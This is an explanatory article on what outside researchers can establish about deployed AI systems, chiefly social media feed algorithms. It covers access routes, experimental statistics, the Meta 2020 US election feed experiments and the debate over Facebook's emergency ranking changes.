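# What Outside Researchers Can and Cannot Establish About Deployed AI Systems

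## What does it mean to study a deployed AI system from outside?

To study a deployed AI system from outside is to study an AI product that a company has released, without working for that company. The system includes the AI model and the software, settings and safeguards around it, as people use them. Academics, journalists and non-profit groups study social media feeds, search engines and chatbots to learn what these systems show people and whether using them changes what people believe, feel or do. The company usually has the model, the records of what each user saw, and the ability to change the product for some users and not others. Outside researchers have to get these from the company or find substitutes.

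A deployed system differs from the model it is built on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that the AI company offers as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply to use it in cybersecurity or biomedical research. The two products could give different answers to the same question about a software flaw, so a test result for one may not hold for others built on the same model.

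### Feed algorithms as AI systems

A feed algorithm is the machine-learned system that selects and orders the posts a social media user sees. It fits the standard definitions of AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. In explaining this definition, the OECD cites recommender systems, which include feed algorithms, as an example of AI that keeps adapting after release.

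The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its feed code, first in 2023 and again in a large update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced that code backwards from the timeline a user sees. When someone opens the "For You" tab, the software goes through four stages:

- It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts, which it finds through models of the user's interests.
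- Machine-learning models score each candidate by predicting how the user will engage with it.
- Filters, some of them before the scoring and some after, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.
- The software mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules.

Since the 2025 update, Grok, X's own large language model, has also helped moderate, label and rank posts. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, which requires none of this prediction.

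### Four routes of access

In a platform partnership, researchers work with the company, using its data and its ability to change the product. The best-known case is the experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. A company can alter a feed at its source, on phones as well as computers, for very large numbers of people. It also has a say in what the researchers study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta had to approve every experimental design in the 2020 project.

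The law can compel a company to hand over data. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health. This access began on 29 October 2025, according to era.gv.at's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025). The European Commission says researchers without vetted status can already use data that is public on the platforms' pages. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot of the scheme, reports that significant barriers remain. The data also covers only what has already happened, and having it does not let a researcher change anyone's feed.

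A third route is through users, who can donate their own data or install a browser extension, a small program that can record the posts a web page loads or rearrange them before they appear. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used an extension to move hostile political posts down or up in the X feeds of 1,256 people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did something similar on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. Researchers can also pay users to change a setting. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, without X's cooperation. In a deactivation study, researchers pay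 randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a set time.

These methods need no permission from the company, but they are limited to what the product offers. Researchers can pay people to switch feeds only if the product lets users choose between feeds. The extensions worked in desktop browsers, but most people read social media on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues could not access X's full stock of posts, so to add hostile posts to a participant's feed, they took them from other participants' feeds.

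In direct testing, the tester feeds inputs to the system and records what comes back, without involving real users. For recommender systems, this is called an algorithm audit. Many audits use sock puppets, which *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes as scripted accounts that act like real users on the platform. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) write in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that the tester controls these accounts completely and needs no help from the platform, but that some systems may detect the fake accounts and treat them differently, and most platforms forbid them in their terms of service. The scripts also imitate people only crudely. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) replaces them with AI agents that reason about each item before acting, which lets the tester change a user's stated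 attributes while keeping the behaviour fixed.

People who test chatbots write prompts and collect the answers. Their access ranges from only querying the model (black-box) to fully inspecting and modifying it (white-box).

Reading the code is a rarer form of direct testing. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies in which only one, a study of news apps, had inspected source code. In their own audit of some 615,000 lines of code published by X, they found 13 dead ends, places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. For example, the code by default multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it, but X can override that number in the live product, and an outsider cannot see whether it has.

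### Three kinds of claim

Outside studies make claims of three kinds, and they need different evidence.

A claim about outputs describes what the system produces, such as which posts it ranks highly or which questions it refuses. Gauthier and colleagues had participants run an extension that saved the first 100 posts under each feed setting, and found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. Researchers can establish this without surveying anyone's opinions, but outputs alone don't show why the system behaves as it does.

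A claim about effects concerns what the system does to the people who use it. Observation is much weaker evidence for such claims than experiment. If heavy users of social media are more depressed, the feed may have made them so, or depressed people may spend more time online. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) concluded from such cases that even generous data sharing might not be enough to establish cause, and that experiments run with the platforms might be the only reliable approach. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disagree, arguing that researchers have many sound techniques for finding causes in observational data, and that journals' preference for experiments on the platforms favours the companies that control those platforms. In the browser-extension studies, researchers have since run experiments on real feeds without needing the platforms' approval, which weakens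 part of the 2022 conclusion.

The remaining kind of claim is about what would happen under other conditions, such as if everyone got the new algorithm, if people used it for ten years, or if the company removed a safeguard. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, which measures how people respond when their own feed changes, cannot measure what would happen if a platform changed the feed for all its users and politicians and journalists adapted what they post. They expect the benefit would be larger in that case, but this is a forecast that their experiment did not test.

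| Route | What the system outputs | What it does to users | What it would do under other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform partnership | Yes, from company records | Yes, by experiment | Only changes the company agrees to try |
| Data the law compels | Yes, within the scope of the request | Only by inference from past behaviour | Only by extrapolation |
| Methods through users | Yes, for the people who volunteer | Yes, by experiment | Only changes an extension or a setting can make |
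| Direct testing | Yes, for the accounts or prompts tried | No | Only inputs the tester thinks to try |

### The vocabulary of experiments

In random assignment, chance decides who gets which version of a product. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any later difference too big to be luck must then come from the version they got.

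People do not always do what an experiment asks of them. Suppose a new feed setting shifts an attitude by 10 points in those who use it, but only 80 of every 100 people assigned to it comply, and nobody in the comparison group uses it. The average difference between the groups as assigned is then 8 points, which is called the intention-to-treat effect. It understates the setting's effect on people who use it, but it keeps the comparison fair. People who comply may differ from people who do not, so dropping the second group would lose the benefit of random assignment. Gauthier and colleagues report intention-to-treat effects, and about 85% of their participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

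A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people differ on an outcome. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Researchers use it as a unit to compare results on different scales. A common outcome in this field is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other. Surveys measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Stray and colleagues found that their alternative algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD on average and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points.

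Every such estimate depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions of the study. Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, with an interval from 0.15 to 4.06. The data are therefore good evidence that the effect is above zero, but they leave its size very uncertain.

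Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan of a study's hypotheses and analyses before the results are in. This makes it harder to test many outcomes and report only the striking ones. Stray and colleagues, for instance, committed in advance to ten outcomes and to pooling their five algorithms. But pre-registration does not protect against testing done before the plan is filed, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a company can try out designs in private until it has one it likes.

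An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. It specifies whose outcome is measured, under which change, compared with what, and after how long. One example is the difference in affective polarization, after seven weeks, between US users of X whom researchers moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed and similar users who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect of moving users the other way is a separate estimand, and the two effects may not be equal and opposite. The question "Does the algorithm polarize people?" is too vague to specify an estimand. Many apparent contradictions between studies arise because the studies estimate different quantities.

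### What a null result excludes

A null result means that a study detected no effect. It rules out only effects large enough for the study to detect, and some studies can miss substantial ones.

Researchers randomly assign 10,000 users of a platform, half to its usual feed algorithm and half to a chronological feed. Three months later they measure the thermometer gap, which has an SD of 25 points. The standard error, which expresses the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, is

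25 × √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.5 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1 point, to either side of the estimate. Suppose the chronological-feed group comes out 0.3 points less polarized. The interval then runs from 1.3 points less to 0.7 points more, and because it contains zero, the researchers report a null result. They have good grounds to reject a 3-point reduction in polarization, but none to reject a 1-point reduction, which lies inside the interval.

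With 400 users instead of 10,000, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the same estimate of 0.3 has an interval from 5.2 points less to 4.6 points more. Both studies could truthfully report "no significant effect", but the smaller one would probably have missed a change as big as the one Stray and colleagues measured. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.4 points in the large study and 7 in the small one. Gauthier and colleagues call their findings on affective polarization "precisely estimated null effects" because the intervals are narrow as well as containing zero.

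Whether a result counts as an effect also depends on the threshold for significance. Researchers who test many outcomes usually demand stronger evidence for each, because with enough tests something will look significant by luck. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who had temporarily left a Meta platform. Considered alone, a difference that large had a 1.5% probability of arising by chance if leaving had no effect, well under the usual 5% limit. Correcting for the number of tests raised the figure to 7.6%, and the drop was reported as a null result. The correction is standard, but a reader who sees only the word "null" would not know how close the result was to the threshold.

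An effect that the large invented study could not rule out can still matter. One point on the thermometer is 0.04 SD, and no single user would notice it. Suppose the platform has 100 million users whose gaps follow a bell curve, averaging 40 points with the chronological feed and 41 with the algorithm. The share of users with a gap above 80 points, who strongly prefer their own side, is about 5.5% with the chronological feed and 5.9% with the algorithm. Before rounding, the difference is 0.46 percentage points, or roughly 460,000 people.

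Stray and colleagues defend their small effect on similar grounds. Other attempts to reduce polarization have shifted thermometer scores by 5.4 points on average, but most were one-off exercises with a limited number of people, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to all its users at once and keep it in place. This assumes that a change tested on scattered volunteers would have the same effect once everybody had it. The true effect could be smaller or, if people influence one another, much larger.

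## What did the 2020 feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram find?

Around the 2020 US election, academics and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed what tens of thousands of consenting users saw on the two platforms and surveyed them about politics before and after the vote. The researchers detected no resulting change in political attitudes, but one experiment reduced participants' knowledge of the news.

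Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study and picked 15 colleagues to join them. Under the agreement, Meta could not block publication, though its role in shaping the research has drawn criticism. The team tested a chronological feed, a feed without reshared posts, and a feed with about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested a feed without political ads. The team also paid some users to leave the platforms.

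### Recruitment and design

From 31 August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of users' feeds. On Facebook the invitation went to 14.6 million people, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The researchers assigned people to groups at random only after they had agreed, so the low share does not undermine the comparison between groups. But it does mean the participants were unusual. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), 54% were Democrats or leaned that way, 51% had a college degree, and they used Facebook more often than its users in general.

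The researchers corrected for this by weighting. If Republicans make up 40% of a platform's users but only 20% of the participants, each Republican's answers count double. For Facebook, Allcott and colleagues based the weights on predicted ideology, number of friends, number of political pages followed and how often people logged in, then adjusted them so that the weighted sample matched Facebook users in race, party and education. A weighted result estimates the change's effect on the average US adult user, but its accuracy depends on which traits the weights include. People who let researchers follow their activity for months may differ from other users in ways that nobody recorded, such as how firmly they hold their views.

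Participants in the feed experiments could answer five surveys. Two came before the treatment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. The third was in October, the fourth opened the day after the election, and the fifth ran over the last two weeks of the treatment. Researchers measured attitudes in the last two surveys, while people's feeds were still altered.

Meta changed the feeds on its own servers, so participants, unlike those in Gauthier and colleagues' study on X, didn't have to remember to stay on an assigned setting.

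### A chronological feed

Andrew Guess of Princeton, with Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford, led the test of the chronological feed. Some participants kept the usual algorithmic feed, and the rest got the chronological one. The test covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), published by Guess's school, Princeton SPIA.

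People who got the chronological feed used the platforms less. The participants were heavy users to begin with. According to the research team's summary, Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, those with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day on Facebook than the average monthly user in the US, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer's primer mistakenly gives 73% as the size of the cut. Some people spent the time elsewhere. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36%, or about two hours over the whole study, and time on YouTube rose by 20%, or about six hours.

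The mix of posts changed too, and not all in one direction:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | Up 15.2% | 5.3% | Up 4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | Up 68.8% | 1.3% | Up 22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | Down 43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

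Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's algorithm in those months showed users less content from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content. Ranking therefore improved the feed in one respect and worsened it in another. Those months may not have been typical, because Meta made emergency ranking changes around the election.

The percentages in the table are changes in each type's share of the feed, and people with the chronological feed also saw less of their feed overall. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to their time on Facebook, the number from untrustworthy sources rose by about a third, not by two-thirds as their share did, and the number of political posts fell by roughly a tenth.

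The chronological feed also showed people less content from both political camps. On Facebook, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made up the difference.

Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce both affective polarization and issue polarization, which is how closely people's policy opinions line up with their party's. They also expected people to know less about the campaign and take less part in politics. These effects did not appear in the surveys on either platform. People with the chronological feed were no less polarized, did about as well on questions about the election and recent news, and reported voting at about the same rate. In the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light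 on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Pan said that a chronological feed is "no silver bullet" for problems such as polarization.

### No reshared posts

Resharing can carry a post far beyond its author's followers, and critics of social media often blame it for spreading inflammatory and false content. Guess, Malhotra and Pan also led an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users in which a random subset saw no reshared posts for three months.

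The Annenberg School for Communication reports that removing reshares cut political content by nearly 20% as a share of the feed, political news by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. People clicked and reacted less, and visited partisan news sites less often through Facebook. Their time on the platform fell by only about 5%, from 73% to 64% above that of the average monthly user. Posts from groups filled most of the space left by friends' reshares.

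Again the researchers found no significant effect on polarization or other political attitudes. But news knowledge fell, and participants without reshares were worse at telling which recent events had really happened. Guess told Princeton SPIA that this was because reshared posts come from trustworthy sources more often than untrustworthy ones, so reshares leave people better informed overall. The fall was clear among participants, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the estimate weighted to represent all Facebook users, so it is uncertain how far it would extend to everyone.

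The same kind of survey, over the same three months, detected a change in what people knew. This makes it harder to attribute the null results on attitudes to treatments too weak to affect anyone or surveys too crude to detect a change.

### Less from like-minded sources

The third feed experiment addressed the fear of echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from their own side and grow more extreme. Nyhan and colleagues worked with 23,377 Facebook users. A Meta machine-learning model gave each user a score from 0 for left-leaning to 1 for right-leaning, and each group or page got the average score of its audience. For half the participants, Facebook then pushed down everything from friends, groups and pages on the participant's own side, including family photographs as well as political posts. The researchers wanted the strongest demotion possible, but stopped at the point where a trial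 run had shown that some people's feeds would be almost empty.

Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the comparison group. On a typical day, the treated group saw 92 such posts out of 255, and the comparison group saw 143 out of 267. The share from sources on the other side was 27.9% instead of 20.7%, but sources with no clear leaning replaced most of the missing like-minded content. The treated group also saw somewhat less uncivil content (2.81% of posts instead of 3.15%) and less from accounts that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation (0.55% instead of 0.76%). A fault in Meta's servers briefly interrupted the treatment on 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day itself.

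People's behavior partly offset the change. They spent about as long on Facebook as before, but they were more likely than the comparison group to click, like or comment on a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to engage with any given post from the other side.

Nyhan and colleagues named eight main attitude outcomes in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth outcome, how consistently people backed candidates from their own ideological side, was 0.056 SD higher in the group that saw less like-minded content. This is the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts, though the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also estimated 272 effects within subgroups, such as strong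 partisans or people whose feeds were very one-sided at the start, and none was significant after correction.

For affective polarization, the data rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so 0.1 SD is nearly five years' growth. The data don't rule out an effect like the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues measured with their alternative algorithms. Nyhan and colleagues state that they could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. That figure appears to apply to the participants, whereas the wider bounds apply to the estimate weighted to all Facebook users. Weighting reduces precision because it makes the result depend more heavily on some people's answers.

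The experiment is therefore good evidence that cutting like-minded content by a third for three months does not greatly change people's politics. It is much weaker evidence against an effect of the size that other feed experiments have reported. It also tested only a reduction, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to push people further into an echo chamber. They acknowledge that increasing like-minded content might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them.

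### No political ads

The advertising experiment was larger and shorter, covering 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users during the six weeks before the election. Meta replaced all political ads in some people's feeds with other ads. For another group on Facebook, it removed only list-targeted ads, which campaigns aim using data they supply themselves, such as lists of supporters or of visitors to their websites.

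When no ads were removed, the average Facebook participant saw 23 political ads a week and the average Instagram participant about 6. But half of the Facebook group saw 9 or fewer, while the top 1% saw 175 or more. Campaigns mostly showed ads to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Allcott and colleagues found that 46% of the presidential ads on Facebook were meant to raise donations and only 26% to persuade.

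Removing the ads had no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, which included knowledge, both kinds of polarization, trust in the election, turnout and vote choice. The bounds are tighter than in the like-minded experiment. They exclude effects above 0.043 SD on polarization, or about two years of the national trend, and above 0.024 SD on how favourably people viewed Donald Trump. For turnout, they exclude anything above roughly 0.7 percentage points. (The paper prints this as 0.0069 percentage points, but the number looks like a proportion.)

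Facebook users who lost only the list-targeted ads voted for Trump slightly more, by 0.027 on a scale where a Trump vote counts as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. If the ads had no effect, a difference that large had a 0.7% probability of arising by chance. It was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, much like the drop in Trump votes among people who left a platform, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise. In this case, though, the researchers had other reasons to suspect chance. Removing every political ad, including the list-targeted ones, had no such effect. The apparent effect was also concentrated among people who would have seen few political ads anyway, and opinions of Trump did not change with it.

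These results don't show that political ads never work. Much of this advertising was not trying to change minds, and people saw it at the end of a campaign that already filled the news. Allcott and colleagues point to evidence that ads could have larger effects earlier in a campaign, or in elections that are less polarized and less heavily covered. The experiment also ran on individual users, so it could not detect effects of the donations, such as those from how the campaigns spent the money.

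### What the rest of Facebook saw

Meta's records also let the team describe what almost all American users saw, without relying on volunteers. Sandra González-Bailón of the University of Pennsylvania and David Lazer of Northeastern University led an analysis of political news links and the 208 million US adults on Facebook who could have seen them. For each link, they compared the users who could have seen it, given their friends, groups and pages, with those who did see it and those who clicked on it or reacted to it.

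Liberals and conservatives saw largely different news. The team measured this with a segregation index, which compares the audiences of the news each side sees. The index was about 0.35 for news sites, meaning that the audience of a site seen by a typical conservative was 35 percentage points more conservative than the audience of one seen by a typical liberal. Segregation was higher in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with. Far more stories had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. Meta's outside fact-checkers rated few political news links "false", but among the false-rated links that users had posted at least 100 times, 97% had more conservatives than liberals in their audience.

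Nyhan and colleagues looked at all content, not only news, and found a milder imbalance. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the other side, but only about one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. News and political posts each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

These measurements of exposure do not show how it affected anyone. Meta changed nothing, so there was no comparison group. Conservatives may have seen more false stories because they followed pages that posted them, and they may have chosen those pages because they already shared their views. Segregation was higher in what people saw than in what they could have seen, but this difference does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm ranks posts partly by what each person has clicked on before. The chronological-feed experiment is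 better evidence of that effect. Removing the ranking lowered the share of like-minded content in the feed by less than six percentage points, which suggests that most of that content comes from whom people follow.

In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. They mapped the spread of each widely shared post as a tree, with the original post at the root and a new branch for every reshare. Most posts that spread widely did so because a page with many followers broadcast them. Misinformation spread more slowly, through long chains of reshares from person to person, and a small number of very active users were responsible for much of its spread.

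The likely reason is a gap in Facebook's rules. The company reduced the visibility of pages after two adverse fact-checks in 90 days and of groups after three, but it did not target individual users in the same way. This also helps explain why the slow spread is not a fixed property of false stories, which might spread by another route on a platform with different rules.

Views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election, as Meta stepped up its moderation. The timing suggests that the moderation worked, but the news, the campaigns and users' behaviour were also changing, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the new measures. The academics asked Meta for more details of what it had done but did not get them, and they call their account "descriptive".

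### The limits the researchers set

The experiments showed that the algorithm strongly shapes what people see and that changing it for a few months does little to their politics, but, as Stroud and Tucker acknowledged, "what we don't know is why". They suggested that three months may have been too short. The platforms had also been part of people's lives for many years by 2020, and people hear about politics from many other places.

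Each of these explanations limits how widely the null results apply. All the experiments took place in the United States during the 2020 election, when most Americans had firm opinions about both candidates and heard about them constantly. Nyhan and colleagues note that persuasion may be especially difficult in such conditions and call for repeating the experiments in countries with different political systems and media.

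The experiments lasted three months, which may have been too short for a new feed to change someone or to undo the effects of years with the old one. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that people who had joined Facebook recently responded differently from long-standing users. That is some evidence against the idea that old habits masked an effect, but very few American adults in 2020 were truly new to social media, and the researchers call for longer experiments and for studies of new users.

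Even a longer experiment would miss effects that spread through friends. People with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook ranked as usual. If the algorithm affects what people write and share, for instance by getting angry posts more likes, that influence reached both groups through their friends, so comparing the groups does not capture it. To measure it, researchers would have to switch whole networks of connected users to the chronological feed at the same time.

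## Did emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm distort the results?

The chronological-feed experiment compared Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and Meta changed the algorithm while the experiment was running. Around the election, the company switched on dozens of temporary "break the glass" measures against misinformation, hate speech and incitement, some of which changed how the algorithm ranked news. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people saw more untrustworthy content with the chronological feed than with the algorithm. The critics estimate that the emergency measures account for between a fifth and a half of that difference. The measures have much less bearing on the null results for political attitudes.

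### What Meta changed

Meta has not published a full list of the measures. González-Bailón and colleagues rebuilt a timeline from a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee on the 6 January attack, reporting by BuzzFeed, and *Broken Code*, a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The memo counts 63 measures and the book 64. They include these:

- From 4 October 2020, Facebook stopped recommending groups less than three weeks old.
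- From 9 October, a "virality circuit breaker" slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites.
- From 15 October, a user could invite at most 100 people to a group. The earlier limit may have been as high as 2,250.
- From 5 November, Facebook pushed down posts whose wording matched claims of voter fraud.
- From 7 November, it gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, which raised some outlets in the feed and lowered others.

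All of these dates fall within the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December.

The public knew about some of this at the time. In December 2020 the New York Times reported that Facebook had confirmed undoing the change to news ranking, in a story Deccan Herald reprinted as *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Meta vice-president Guy Rosen (2021) wrote that the company had acted on warning signs such as spikes in reported content. It turned some measures off gradually as those signs faded and left many in place until the inauguration in January.

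### The letter to *Science*

Guess and colleagues did not mention the emergency changes in their paper. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that the omission could mislead readers into thinking Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

Their evidence came from a separate dataset that Meta shares with outside academics, which records how often users viewed each widely shared link. They used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to classify more than a thousand news outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

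*Science* published the letter in September 2024 with a reply from Guess and colleagues and an editorial, *Context matters in social media*. In the editorial, Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote that the original finding had surprised many observers who thought Facebook contributed to political division. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter alone would provide.

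The researchers in the original study assigned people to feeds at random, and Meta's changes to the algorithm did not undo that. Their result is a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm as it ran in those three months, and their abstract ties the findings to the 2020 election and the study period. The letter's claim that the changing algorithm "affects the validity" of the study is therefore right only about extending the result to other times. The paper's caveat does not fully address that problem. Guess and colleagues warned that results might differ if researchers replaced the usual algorithm with something other than a chronological feed, but they did not warn that the algorithm was running differently than usual that autumn.

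The two sides may disagree little about the facts. Guess, Malhotra and Pan, who led the experiment, also co-wrote the later study with González-Bailón and colleagues. In that study, they favor the explanation that misinformation fell before the election because Meta stepped up its moderation, with the emergency measures speeding the process.

### How solid is the 24%?

The 24% figure compares one period with another across the whole platform, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed after election day. Only 51 of the figure's 126 days fell inside the experiment. González-Bailón and colleagues found that views of widely shared misinformation also varied during this period, jumping the day after the election, sinking to very low levels in late November, and rising again in December after Meta had withdrawn many of the measures. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their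 dates do not match the experiment's, and add that a surge in false stories about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case 24% is too low.

Another analysis, by Bandy and Diakopoulos, points to a weaker effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) describes their study of browsing data from 1.3 million US desktop users. After the change to news ranking in November, daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but those publishers' traffic hardly changed from month to month. The study measured visits rather than views in the feed, so the two findings could both be right.

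The letter and the original paper also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues looked at the share of news views that went to poorly rated outlets, while Guess and colleagues looked at the share of all content that came from sources with repeated reports of false posts. Neither measures misinformation directly. González-Bailón and colleagues found that individual users started 89% of the widely shared posts that fact-checkers rated false, and a label for untrustworthy pages, groups and websites misses most of those posts. They also think many posts from "untrustworthy" sources are accurate.

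In the body of the letter *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues call the drop "likely due to" the algorithm changes, but in the abstract they say they "demonstrate" that the measures reduced misinformation in the experiment's comparison group. They cannot establish that from their data, which covers Facebook users in general and does not identify the people in the experiment.

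### Working out the difference

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. This is the same result as the 68.8% increase for people who switched to the chronological feed, but with the chronological feed as the baseline. If the chronological feed's level is 100, the algorithmic feed's is 59.1.

Suppose the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's level by 24% for a fraction *f* of the experiment and left the chronological feed alone. Without them, the algorithmic feed's level would have been

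59.1 / (1 − 0.24 × *f*).

The answer depends on how long the measures were working:

| Assumption about the 24% drop | Algorithmic feed without the measures | Gap to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| It affected both feeds equally | 59.1 | 41% |
| Only the algorithmic feed, from 3 November (51 of 91 days) | 68.3 | 32% |
| Only the algorithmic feed, 9 October to 10 December (63 days) | 70.9 | 29% |
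| Only the algorithmic feed, throughout | 77.8 | 22% |

Bagchi and colleagues used the 3 November start for their measurement. The October start follows González-Bailón and colleagues, who treat 9 October to 10 December as a period of intense moderation. The last row is the least realistic, because the experiment began before most of the measures did. Every row except the first assumes that people's viewing was spread evenly over the period, and that the untrustworthy share of the whole feed fell by 24%, as the untrustworthy share of news views did.

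They also assume that the measures did not affect the chronological feed. That is reasonable for measures that lower a post's ranking score, because a feed sorted by time does not use the score. But some of the 63 measures were not changes to the news feed algorithm, although Bagchi and colleagues describe them all that way. A cap on group invitations, for example, limits who joins a group, and therefore what people see in either kind of feed. To the extent that such measures produced the drop, the true gap is closer to 41%.

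In every row, the algorithm still shows people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed does. The emergency measures would have had to cut the level of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 41% throughout the experiment, or by 73% from 3 November onwards, to remove the gap. The letter gives good reason to estimate a smaller gap, but not to think that the everyday algorithm showed people more untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would.

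### What about attitudes?

Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, though they suggest that other results from the experiment might not replicate either. The emergency measures could plausibly have hidden an effect on polarization. People who left the algorithm saw less uncivil content, which might have calmed them, but more untrustworthy content, which might have done the opposite. If Meta had made the algorithmic feed unusually free of such content, leaving it would have brought fewer benefits than in an ordinary year.

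Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the average Facebook feed with the algorithm and about 4.4% with the chronological feed. On the assumption least favourable to the original paper, the algorithm's figure would have been 3.4% without the emergency changes. That difference of 0.8 percentage points is about one post in 120. It would be surprising if it had concealed a large change in people's politics, but it could more easily have concealed a change as small as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues later measured. The emergency changes also pushed down hate speech and incitement, and nobody outside Meta can say by how much.

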